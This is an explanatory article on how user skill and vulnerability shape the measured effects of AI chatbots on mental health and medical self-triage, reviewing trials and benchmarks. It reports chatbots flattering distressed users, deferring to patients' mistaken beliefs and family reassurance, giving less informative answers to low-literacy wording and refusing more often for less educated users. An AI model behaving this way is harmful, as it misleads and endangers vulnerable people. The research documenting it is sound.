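# How user skill changes the measured harms and benefits of AI chatbots

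## What user skill is and how an average can hide it

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT are programs that converse in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of what a user types. Many people now ask chatbots for emotional support and health advice, and researchers have begun to measure whether this helps or harms them. The answer depends partly on the chatbot and may also depend on user skill, meaning what a person brings that helps them use a chatbot well.

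Nadia and Tom are two invented chatbot users. Each has fallen out with a brother, sleeps badly and feels worthless, and each asks the same chatbot, in the same words, whether the quarrel was their fault. Both get the same warm answer, that they did what they could and that some distance might be healthy. Nadia, who has spent two years in therapy, notices that the chatbot has only her side of the story. She tells it so, asks how her brother might describe the quarrel, and discusses the response with a friend. Tom, who has never had therapy, takes the chatbot's reassurance as a verdict and stops ringing his brother.

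Real users differ in much the same way. Purohit and Heuer (2026), in *A Conditional Companion*, interviewed 20 people in the UK who had conditions such as depression or anxiety and used chatbots for support. One, a teacher, liked that "you can kick back on it" and demand different advice. Another called ChatGPT a friend "because I know it'll never lie to me". Everyone in the study had been in therapy, so therapy alone can't explain the difference between these two men.

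### Four parts of user skill

AI literacy is knowing what AI systems can and cannot do, and being able to use and question them. Nadia's remark that the chatbot has heard only one side is a small example. Official definitions are broader. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* (2026) includes attitudes as well as knowledge and skills. *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026) describes a framework that also teaches pupils to set healthy boundaries and decide when not to use AI.

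Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use health information. *Health Literacy in Healthy People 2030*, from the US Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion, adds that people use this information to make decisions for others as well as for themselves. If a chatbot lists tiredness and low mood as signs of both depression and an underactive thyroid, a user with good health literacy understands that the list is not a diagnosis and that a blood test could show whether their thyroid is underactive.

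Another part of user skill is experience of therapy, which gives a person something to compare the chatbot with. One of Purohit and Heuer's interviewees used ChatGPT to work through what his therapist had told him. Several said that in a real crisis they would want a human. One said that "anybody who has not had therapy should not consult ChatGPT", but he had had therapy himself, and the study did not include anyone who had not.

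The last part, critical distance, is the habit of treating a chatbot's words as suggestions to check rather than as the judgement of an authority or a friend. *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (2026) quotes users of Ash, an AI app for mental health support, who showed a lot of it. One complained that "all it does is reaffirm that I am on the correct path".

A user can argue with a chatbot at length without checking anything it says, for example by asking again until it gives a comfortable answer. Nadia instead asked for the view she would rather not hear. Purohit and Heuer regard the power to reject advice and ask for more as partly an illusion of control, because a distressed person may not steer the conversation anywhere useful.

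A person can have one part of user skill without the others. None of the 20 interviewees mentioned false statements by a chatbot. Either they had encountered none, which Purohit and Heuer would find surprising, or they had not recognised the ones they saw. In the second case, years of therapy had not taught them to spot invented facts.

### Skill and vulnerability

Vulnerability means circumstances that make a bad outcome more likely or more severe, such as psychosis, isolation or debt. It often accompanies low skill, and researchers sometimes measure the two together. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), professionals wrote profiles of imaginary users at low, medium and high vulnerability, considering debt, isolation and chronic illness alongside low technical literacy. This is a sensible way to find advice that is dangerous for people in serious trouble,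 but it cannot show how much of the danger comes from low skill.

The first is Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional described in the case report *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025). She had worked with language models, though never with chatbots, and had "a firm understanding of how such technologies work". She also took a prescription stimulant and had just gone 36 hours without sleep. Over another sleepless night, she pressed ChatGPT to help her find a digital version of her dead brother. ChatGPT warned that it could not replace him, but it also told her, "You're not crazy." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital with delusions and racing speech. Her doctors considered a brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis.

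So a user can know how the technology works and still come to harm when she is ill enough. Jutla (2026), in *AI Literacy Is a Deflection of Responsibility*, goes further and concludes from the case that a conversational interface persuades even people who know better, and that talk of educating users shifts blame away from the companies that design and market it. One case is not enough to establish this, because the patient had not slept that night, and the same knowledge might protect a user who is rested. Such cases also seem to be rare, at least in medical records. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* counted 28 patients, 0.013% of those receiving mental health care.

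The other hard case is a man who reads with difficulty and whose daughter goes through every chatbot answer with him before he acts on it. His own health literacy is low, but his risk may not be high. Health researchers call the skills that other people add to a person's own "distributed health literacy". Muscat, Gessler and colleagues (2022), in *Seeking a deeper understanding of 'distributed health literacy'*, screened 642 studies of the idea, kept ten, and found no questionnaire that measures it directly. A study that tests only the father's reading will classify him as low-skill, and if he does well, his result will make low skill look harmless. His daughter's support is part of his circumstances, because it lowers his vulnerability without changing his skill.

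### With the chatbot and without it

We can't know whether Ms. A. would have fallen ill that week if she had never opened ChatGPT. Sleep loss and stimulants might have been enough, and Pierre and colleagues point out that her delusions returned three months later largely without encouragement from the chatbot. All research on what chatbots do to people has the same problem, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot.

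The effect of a chatbot on a person is the difference between their outcome with it and what their outcome would have been over the same period without it. If *Y*(1) is Tom's wellbeing after a month with the chatbot and *Y*(0) is his wellbeing after that month without it, the effect is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). If, on a scale from 0 to 100, he reaches 40 with the chatbot and would have reached 46 without it because he would have rung his brother, the effect on him is −6. Nadia reaches 58 with the chatbot and would have reached 50 without it, so the effect on her is +8.

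We can know both numbers for people like Tom only because we invented them. A real person either uses the chatbot that month or doesn't, so we can observe only one of the two outcomes. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, a phrase that goes back to Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. *Identifying culture as cause* gives the example of a headache pill: whoever takes it never learns how their head would have felt without it, and a larger sample doesn't change that.

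Comparing Tom with his own past doesn't help either. If he started the month at 35, he has gained five points and may well recommend the chatbot to others, even though he would have gained six more without it.

Researchers can estimate the average effect, which is the mean difference in outcome between people given the chatbot and comparable people not given it. For Nadia and Tom together, it is +1. A randomised trial estimates the average effect by assigning people to receive the chatbot or not at random, so that the two groups differ at the start only by chance. A subgroup effect is the average effect among people who share a characteristic, such as having had therapy.

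### Moderators, predictors, mediators and confounders

If people like Nadia gain and people like Tom lose, experience of therapy is a moderator, meaning that the size or direction of the treatment's effect varies with it. *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews* (Pincus, Miles and colleagues, 2011) recommends measuring a possible moderator before randomly assigning the treatment, because the treatment may affect anything measured later. A moderator need not cause the difference in effect. Nadia may also have more money and more friends than Tom, and a trial that randomly assigns only chatbots does not rule out those explanations. Sending Tom to therapy would therefore not necessarily change his −6 to her +8.

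A predictor is a characteristic associated with better or worse outcomes, whether or not it changes the effect. For example, Tom lives alone, and people who live alone may report lower wellbeing whether or not they use a chatbot. Pincus and colleagues use the term only for characteristics that do not change the effect.

A mediator is a variable through which a treatment produces some of its effect on the outcome. Tom's phone calls to his brother are a mediator because the chatbot's answer led him to stop calling, and the silence made him feel worse.

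A confounder influences both who uses a chatbot and how they do afterward, which makes the two look connected even when the chatbot has no effect. Outside a trial, people choose whether to use a chatbot, which researchers call self-selection. A person in deep distress is more likely than others to use one, and also more likely to be in distress a month later. *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine* describes the same problem in medicine, where a patient's condition affects both the treatment and the result.

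Predictors and moderators are easy to confuse in a statement such as "lonelier users did worse." Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Each extra point of loneliness at the start, on a scale from 1 to 4, was associated with an extra 0.88 of a point at the end, so lonely people mostly stayed lonely. The study had no group without a chatbot, so that coefficient cannot show whether the chatbot affected lonely people differently from everyone else. The invented figures below show why.

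| | With the chatbot | Without it, case A | Without it, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final loneliness, lonely at the start | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Final loneliness, not lonely at the start | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In case A, the chatbot lowers loneliness by 0.1 for everybody, so starting loneliness strongly predicts later loneliness but doesn't moderate the chatbot's effect. In case B, the chatbot makes lonely people lonelier by 0.3 and still helps the rest by 0.1, so starting loneliness is a worrying moderator. A study in which everyone uses a chatbot yields only the first column of numbers, which is the same in both cases. Evidence of moderation requires comparing the effect on lonely people with the effect on the rest, as statistical tests for moderation do.

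Fang and colleagues did find some differences of this kind, but in comparisons between versions of the chatbot. Participants who were highly emotionally dependent on it at the first measurement ended up less dependent if they used an expressive voice version than if they used text. This helps in choosing a version for such people, but not in deciding whether to give them a chatbot. Fang and colleagues also took the first measurement after a week of use, which is later than Pincus and colleagues would allow.

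### How +0.26 can hide a loss

Suppose that 80% of the people in a trial are skilled users like Nadia and that the chatbot improves their wellbeing by 0.4 standard deviations on average. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's scores spread, and researchers use it to compare results across different scales.) The other 20% are more like Tom, and they lose 0.3. The average effect is

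0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.3) = 0.32 − 0.06 = +0.26.

The average of +0.26 is correct but describes neither group. A paper that reports only this average appears to show success, even though in a trial where 1,000 people receive the chatbot, 200 belong to a group that would on average have been better off without it. Recruiting more people in the same proportions would only make the estimate of 0.26 more precise. *Individualized prescriptive inference in ischaemic stroke* describes the extreme case, in which two groups of equal size have opposite responses and the average tends towards zero however large or careful the trial.

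A moderator is hidden when a study did not measure, vary or report it. User skill is a hidden moderator here if nobody asked the participants about therapy or tested their AI literacy. The average of 0.26 also depends on the mix of people, and would be lower if the sample had fewer skilled users. The share of people harmed may not be exactly 20%, because the −0.3 is also an average and some of the people like Tom may have gained. Estimating that share requires other methods.

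None of this shows that any particular average hides a group of people who are worse off. The same kind of uncertainty is long-standing in psychiatry. According to *Estimating heterogeneity of treatment effect in psychiatric clinical trials*, antidepressants improve depression scores by about two points on average, less than the three to seven points considered clinically relevant. Many people assume that some patients benefit far more, and they may be right, but the average alone isn't evidence of that.

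Less skilled users may instead gain the most from a chatbot, because its effect depends as much on what a person would have had without it as on what it provides. Nadia already knows how to question a harsh thought, and she has a friend to ring. Without a brother to call, Tom might have had nothing. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) asked people who had turned to AI for emotional support about possible reasons, including that professional help cost too much or would not come soon enough. Purohit and Heuer cite a median wait of 45 days in the UK between referral and the second contact with care, and 251 days for the slowest tenth, and they call their interviewees' use of ChatGPT rational in that light. Even a mediocre conversation with a chatbot could do some good for someone who would otherwise have no help for eight months.

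With the same 80/20 split between skilled and less skilled users, a chatbot that helped skilled users by 0.2 standard deviations and less skilled users by 0.5 would also have an average effect of +0.26.

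## What users tell the chatbot and what they take from its answer

Nadia and Tom typed the same words, but real people with the same problem usually write different messages. One mentions a stiff neck and another leaves it out, and the chatbot can work only with the message it receives. Useful information can be lost at this stage and again when people decide what to do with the answer. One large trial measured the loss at both points.

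### Ten illnesses to act out

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and asked them to imagine being ill. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The scenarios used everyday language and included irrelevant details, so that participants had to work out what mattered. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions for each scenario, and naming any one of them counted as correct.

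The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively, and the control group could use whatever it normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

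| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using them named one in their final answers in fewer than 34.5%. The control group, who used their usual sources, named one in more than 40% of cases, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, and their odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. So on this measure, giving people a chatbot instead of their usual sources made their answers worse on average.

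The groups did not differ detectably in how often they chose the right course of action, and about 43% of all answers were right. The models alone were right only 56.3% of the time, so a participant who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would have gained about 13 percentage points. The 60-point fall, from 95% to 35%, was in naming conditions. Choosing the right action, such as going to hospital with a brain haemorrhage, matters more than naming the condition, and the models' own judgement was a large part of the problem in wrong choices of action.

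For naming conditions, we can see roughly where the loss happened. In conversation the three models named a relevant condition about 69% of the time on average. Some 26 points had therefore gone before the chatbot suggested anything useful, and at least another 34 went between its suggestions and the participant's final answer. (Language models playing the patients reached 60.7%, so a good deal of this depends on having real people in the conversation.)

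### What people leave out

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each pairing of a model with a scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, either on their own or in reply to the model's questions. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which might have pointed to gallstones.

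People without medical training don't know which details a diagnosis depends on, so it would be harsh to call them careless for leaving some out. Doctors spend years learning to ask for those details. People also leave out important details when they use chatbots in ordinary life. Studies of simulated patients, such as *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), can only imitate this, but *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) analyses real conversations about health. It describes a patient who asked how to reduce a lab value and only later added that a clinician had called it genetic and not something to act on.

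Many questions are even shorter. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) collected 222 questions that people commonly type into search engines, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?", and put them to four chatbots in late 2024. Physicians judged 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's to be problematic, with the other two chatbots in between. They judged 5% to 13% of answers to be unsafe, depending on the chatbot. They counted it as a fault if a chatbot failed to ask a necessary question, such as whether someone asking about "period bleeding" has already been through menopause. The researchers sent each question once and scored the first reply, so missing details could not be added in later messages.

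Participants in the Oxford trial had an easier job than real patients in one respect, because they could read the whole case on a screen, while real patients first have to notice their symptoms. But real patients also feel the pain, and they have more reason to describe it well than someone paid £2.25 to take a survey. Nobody knows which of these differences matters more.

Other users told the model enough about their symptoms but asked too narrow a question. Asking "Could this be related to stress?" can lead the model to discuss stress even if the symptoms suggest something else.

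In two transcripts about the brain haemorrhage, participants sent GPT-4o very similar messages describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only one of them had said that the headache came on suddenly, which doctors treat as a warning sign of a bleed. But a bad headache with a stiff neck is worrying however it began, and a doctor who hadn't been told how it began would have asked.

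Telling the model more did not always help. In two conversations, the model started with correct suggestions and added wrong ones as the user supplied details. In two others, it focused on a single irrelevant term, which in one case was "Saudi Arabia". In another, it gave a participant in the UK part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Some participants coped with this. When Llama 3 misread the symptoms of renal colic, the pain that a kidney stone causes, the user corrected it and reached the right conclusion. Another participant deliberately held back some information and used it later to check the model's suggestions. Checking the chatbot and telling it everything both look like skill, but they can conflict, because holding back information also leaves the model without what it needs to give a good answer.

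### Asking the question the other way round

Two people can also supply the same facts and get different answers because their wording favors different conclusions. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6,614 pairs of questions about medical treatments. One version might be "Does X work for Y?" and the other "Does X not work for Y?" Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered both versions from the same summaries of clinical trials. Another model then judged whether the two answers reached the same conclusion.

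Answers to the positive and negative versions of a question agreed in 72.0% of pairs. When the researchers asked the positive version twice as a baseline, the answers agreed 76.2% of the time. Negative framing therefore lowered agreement by about four percentage points, while nearly a quarter of answers changed direction even when the question stayed the same. The effect of framing is statistically clear (the odds of agreement fell by about a fifth), but for a single user, random variation between answers matters more.

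The inconsistency grew over a four-turn conversation in which the user cited a friend's experience and online testimonials, then asked for confirmation, then announced a decision. Such a conversation is closer to how a worried person talks than a single neat question.

Yun and colleagues also compared technical with plain wording, which they used as a stand-in for low health literacy, and found no significant difference in how much the framing mattered. Plain wording did not make users easier to mislead in this way, though whether it brings less detailed answers is a separate question. Skill might still help if it includes the habit of asking again with the opposite framing, as Nadia did about her brother. This gives users a chance of finding out that an answer is unreliable, which they would have no reason to suspect if they asked only whether a treatment works and saw one answer.

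A user might mention a relative's reassurance simply to be thorough, but that detail can also change the chatbot's answer. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports how ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, answered 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. In borderline cases, the odds that the recommendation would shift were 11.7 times higher when family or friends played down the symptoms, and most shifts were towards less urgent care. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6, but even the low end is a large effect.

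A patient's own theory of their illness can have a similar effect. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, models acting as clinicians changed their diagnoses to match the mistaken beliefs of simulated patients, even when the patient blamed an unrelated organ. Some of these patients used textbook terms, such as "chronic frontal sinusitis with cutaneous fistula", which a layperson is unlikely to use, as the paper notes. The results are good evidence that a patient's mistaken belief can change a model's diagnosis, but they don't reliably show how often this happens with ordinary people.

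### Choosing from the answer

The larger loss in the Oxford trial came after the chatbot replied. The chatbot suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Participants then named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list, only slightly higher than the chatbot's share.

Part of the fall from 69% to below 34.5% occurs because participants wrote down fewer conditions than the chatbot suggested. Picking an average of 1.33 out of 2.21 suggestions at random would keep any given one about 60% of the time, and 60% of 69% is about 41%. This is a rough calculation, since conversations with more suggestions were also more likely to contain a right one. But it suggests that many participants were choosing almost at random, and people who can't tell good suggestions from bad ones gain little from a chatbot that offers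 both.

When asked to justify their choices, two participants seem to have judged the model as they would a person. One said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A confident tone is a poor guide to whether a suggestion is right, because a model can write a wrong suggestion as fluently as a right one.

The way chatbots write makes the choice harder. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models advise patients on seeking care, gives the example of a reply to a dizzy user. The reply contains relevant medical content, but the one thing the situation calls for, a clarifying question, comes only at the end, where someone who is actively dizzy may never reach it. For the same reason, Draelos and colleagues told their physicians to mark down long answers with the critical fact in the last lines. A reader with good health literacy might skim for the instruction to see a doctor, while others may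 take the first item listed as the main point.

People did not necessarily notice that the chatbot had failed to help them. Participants who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they named fewer relevant conditions and did no better at choosing where to seek care.

### Whether education or experience mattered

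Before the scenarios, Bean and colleagues asked participants about their education, English fluency, internet use, medical expertise and experience with language models. Medical expertise overlaps with health literacy, and experience with language models overlaps with AI literacy, so these questions come close to a test of user skill. However, the researchers analyze all five characteristics only in the supplement and draw no conclusion from that analysis in the article. Their argument relies on the averages and the transcripts, which do not establish that skilled participants did better than the rest.

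The article also describes the supplementary analysis as a test of confounding. Random assignment already addresses most of that concern, and the relevant question here is whether any of the five variables is a moderator.

If none of the five characteristics changed the chatbot's effect, that would be evidence against the idea that general education or practice with chatbots is decisive. It would be weaker evidence against a narrower idea that fits the transcripts better, which is that the useful skill is knowing what a doctor would want to hear. Somebody can have a degree and use ChatGPT every day without realising that they should mention how quickly a headache came on. A null result for medical expertise would be harder to reconcile with the narrower idea, but a sample that resembles the general population contains few experts, so the estimate for them would be imprecise.

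The averages limit how common the necessary skill could have been. Suppose some participants matched the models' 94.9% and everyone else failed every time. The skilled participants could then have given at most 0.345 ÷ 0.949 of the answers, or about 36%. Any success among the others would make that share smaller. So in at least 64% of cases, in groups chosen to resemble the UK adult population, people did worse than the model could alone. For this task, most people were probably in Tom's position rather than Nadia's.

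### Newer models

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are now old, so better models might have closed the gap. Science News quotes Mahdi, one of the trial's senior researchers, as saying that "the problem was interaction with people" and not medical knowledge. That is a fair answer for naming conditions, where the models had little room to improve, but it is less convincing for choosing a course of action, which the models alone got wrong more than 40% of the time.

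In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the trial's researchers says that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. The test of ChatGPT Health offers some support, since the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. But the test used written cases and no human users, so it doesn't show whether people still struggle to use newer systems. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that part of the measured failure comes from the way such tests pose their questions.

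Better evidence comes from people asking about their own symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini. One let the user guide the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and two of these worked through the questions that medical students learn to ask. When participants later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the researchers could compare it with the chatbot's list. The four chatbots that asked for more information were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-guided one. Their five suggestions included the right diagnosis 72% to 78% of the time.

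A chatbot that asks where the pain is relies less on user skill, because the user does not have to know to mention it. People also seem willing to answer. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed a health question of their own with both Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version trained to ask for context. They rated the version that asked questions as more helpful and better tailored to them. The study did not check whether the answers were right.

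We can't tell from either study whether the gap in the Oxford trial has closed. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list but not what the user concluded from it, which is the step where Oxford participants lost the most. Their 72% to 78% corresponds to the middle row of the table above, where older models scored 66% to 73% on different cases and under a different scoring rule. Every participant used a chatbot, so there is no comparison with a search engine or the NHS website. The accuracy figures also come only from people who had seen a clinician and reported back, and they are not broken down by health literacy or experience with AI. Their trial does show that the accuracy lost when users describe their case depends on the chatbot's design as well as on the user.

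Two other trials address the remaining step more directly. One is Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, which is still recruiting. It compares an ordinary chat window with a structured one designed to keep users from describing their symptoms incompletely or misreading the advice.

Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, the other study, is larger and has finished. It enrolled 6,360 adults in 2025 and assigned them to a DeepSeek model or a search engine. Each participant read a short case and gave a diagnosis and a level of care, then used the assigned tool and answered again. Asking twice improves on the Oxford design because it shows who was already right and who changed a right answer to a wrong one. The registry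 entry gives no results yet, and its exclusion rules are a concern for anyone studying less skilled users. Participants needed a record of good work on earlier online surveys. The researchers also planned to drop anyone who finished in under six minutes with the chatbot or three with the search engine, and anyone who gave "don't know" as a diagnosis. That last rule would remove people who still didn't know what the illness might be after using the chatbot, so the data would leave out people it had failed to help.

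## How chatbots answer less skilled users differently

A user who gives a chatbot all the relevant facts can still get a poorer answer than someone who gives the same facts in more educated language. The wording of a question carries signs of the writer's education, fluency and medical knowledge, and the chatbot's answer may vary with those signs. Users are unlikely to notice the difference because they don't see each other's answers.

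### Sixty questions asked 4,320 ways

Yun and colleagues tested plain wording but did not establish whether it leads to less substantial answers. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, tested this by keeping the medical content of each question the same and varying how it was asked. Two medically trained members of the team wrote 60 low-risk questions from medical guidelines, on subjects such as vaccines, osteoporosis and anxiety. GPT-5.4 then rewrote each question in eight ways: in English or Chinese, in a formal or colloquial register, and with signs of high or low health literacy. The same two people reviewed all 480 versions. The team combined each version with three openings, such as a polite greeting, and three framings, which made 4,320 prompts. In the framings, the user cited a medical authority, said they knew the chatbot was not a doctor, or added nothing.

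One formal, high-literacy version asks about the HPV vaccine's "mechanism of immune protection". The colloquial, low-literacy version begins "What ages can people get the 9-type HPV shot" and then asks how the shot helps protect the body. Health literacy here describes how the question is worded, and no real patients took part.

Five models answered every prompt, and GPT-5.4-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5, with higher scores worse. The main measure, which Xu and colleagues call underinformative simplification, rises when an answer leaves out something the reader needs to judge their own situation, such as a threshold, a timeline or a warning sign. Plain language alone does not raise it. Separate scores cover completeness and whether the answer gives concrete next steps. People also scored 230 of the answers, and their scores on the main measure matched GPT-5.4-mini's 82% of the time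 and never differed by more than a point.

The index of differential treatment is a subtraction. For health literacy it is

index = score (English, formal, low literacy) − score (English, formal, high literacy),

so a positive number means that the low-literacy wording got the less informative answer. The index was positive for all five models, between 0.081 and 0.152. Averaging over both languages and both registers gives similar gaps:

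| | Average score, all wordings | Increase with low-literacy wording | Comparisons flagged as worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.295 | +0.158 | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.323 | +0.150 | 16.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.947 | +0.100 | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.159 | +0.097 | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.245 | +0.090 | 12.8% |

The last column counts comparisons in which the low-literacy wording did worse by a full point on any of the three scores, or by half a point on their average.

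These effects are small on a five-point scale. The choice of model mattered more, since Llama scored about 0.65 points worse than GPT-5.4 on the same prompts. But some individual losses were larger than the average. For GPT-5.4, the low-literacy wording scored exactly one point worse in 510 of 2,160 matched pairs, and at least two points worse in another 53. Those pairs alone would make the average score at least (510 + 2 × 53) ÷ 2,160 = 0.285 points worse. The actual difference was 0.158, so the low-literacy wording must have received the better answer in some of the other pairs. If most of those differences were a single point, this happened in about one pair in eight, which means the low-literacy wording was about twice as likely to receive a worse answer as a better one, and the score was the same in most pairs.

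Casual language had almost no effect on the main score, so the loss seems to be linked to missing medical terms and looser structure. In English, prompts that began by acknowledging that the chatbot was not a doctor got slightly less informative answers than prompts with no such preface, and prompts that cited an authority did even worse.

Xu and colleagues also tested the models on 300 real posts from Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. The models that gave thin answers to the invented prompts tended to give thin answers to the real posts too, which supports the ranking of models. But this test didn't compare more and less literate writers, so the evidence for the literacy gap still comes from the rewritten questions.

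### Accurate but incomplete

The two medically trained reviewers checked 230 answers for factual errors and found none, but the answers varied in how much they left out. In one matched pair, GPT-5.4 had to explain how to choose foods with a low glycaemic index, a measure of how much a food raises blood sugar. Its answer to the high-literacy wording gave the cutoff, an index of 55 or less, and explained how it relates to blood sugar after meals. Its answer to the low-literacy wording was fluent and correct but included neither. A benchmark that scores only accuracy would give both answers full marks.

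Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models*, ran something close to such a benchmark. They reworded multiple-choice medical exam questions for different kinds of user and gave them to GPT-5.4-mini. The model answered 82.4% correctly in low-literacy wording and 82.6% in the original. Adding expert instructions to reason step by step raised the figure to 83.4%. Only the gap between the lowest and highest figures was statistically significant, and it was one of ten comparisons, so even that one-percentage-point difference may be partly chance. Multiple-choice questions also miss the kind of loss that *MIRA* measured, because the model only has to pick an option and the user never needs the explanation.

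Chatbots can also be less accurate when a patient's account is less like textbook language. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a model retell 1,000 exam cases in three voices: a clinician, a patient under financial strain, and a patient who describes illness through family, tradition and metaphor. Twelve open models averaged 63.5% accuracy with the clinician's voice, 54.6% with the financially strained patient's and 53.1% with the other patient's. In one case of frontotemporal dementia, the clinical version reads "no hallucinations" and the patient's version reads "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of 11 models diagnosed the clinical version correctly, but eight of 11 diagnosed the patient's version as Lewy body dementia, which typically involves seeing things that aren't there.

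Singh and colleagues changed more than vocabulary, since the patients' accounts were more than twice as long as the clinical ones and most contained extra medical details, such as a home remedy. Missing facts cannot explain the whole gap, because it was still 6.8 points in 84 cases where the financial-strain version happened to include the full original text. The models were also small, with at most 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a leading chatbot might perform better. Jin and colleagues found a near-zero gap in a stronger model, but their rewordings were also milder, so we can't tell whether the model or the wording explains the smaller gap.

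### Earlier tests with biographies and typing errors

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) found much cruder differences in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They placed a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science or common misconceptions. On the questions about misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English. Claude Opus refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. GPT-4 almost never refused a question.

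One comparison used user biographies that were nearly identical except for education. Claude answered 94.8% of the science questions correctly for a highly educated Iranian user and 69.3% for a less educated one. GPT-4 showed no significant difference in the same comparison.

The biographies are very artificial. One introduces Alexei, from a "small village in Russia", who fishes, mends old cars and likes folk music. Few users would write this before asking about the water cycle. Some of Claude's answers suggest that it was playing the person described. Asked about beating inflation, it replied, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." Part of the lost accuracy may therefore come from Claude answering as Alexei, which is a different failure from answering him less well. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies caricature people, but defend the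 design by pointing to ChatGPT's memory feature, which can carry personal details from one conversation into the next.

Refusals of this kind may have become rarer. The five models in *MIRA* almost never avoided a question, however it was worded. But Xu and colleagues used only low-risk questions and no biographies.

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, used more natural material: health questions from Reddit and messages attached to invented cancer cases. They added typing errors, hesitant phrases such as "sort of" and "maybe", or colourful language, and checked whether four models changed their advice. A model's advice can vary from run to run, so the researchers subtracted the changes that occurred when they repeated the original message.

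| | Extra changes in advice on managing at home | Extra cases wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Colourful wording | 12.9 points | 5.9 points |

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes a 7 to 9 percent rise in suggestions to manage at home, but in the paper that figure is the rate at which advice changed in either direction. The second column is more worrying because it covers patients who should have seen a doctor but were told to stay at home. Overall accuracy did not change, so corrections elsewhere must have offset these mistakes, but the patients who got the wrong advice could still be harmed.

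A follow-up study, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), gave altered messages to 36 medical students as well as to models. The students' decisions depended less on the patient's style than the models' did. People with some medical training are apparently swayed less often by how a message is written than GPT-4 and Llama 3 were.

### Possible causes

One explanation is that models match the style of the person they are answering. *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that people whose writing is less organised or uses a narrower vocabulary get answers with the same qualities. This is a problem for people who want help with an email because their English is weak. The pattern did not hold for grammar and spelling, as prompts with fewer such errors tended to get slightly worse writing in the answer.

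Chatbots matching a user's writing style could explain why an answer uses shorter words, but not necessarily why it omits a cutoff. Xu and colleagues suggest that models may infer low expertise from the user's wording and then simplify the medical content along with the language. They also mention that the training data may represent some ways of writing better than others.

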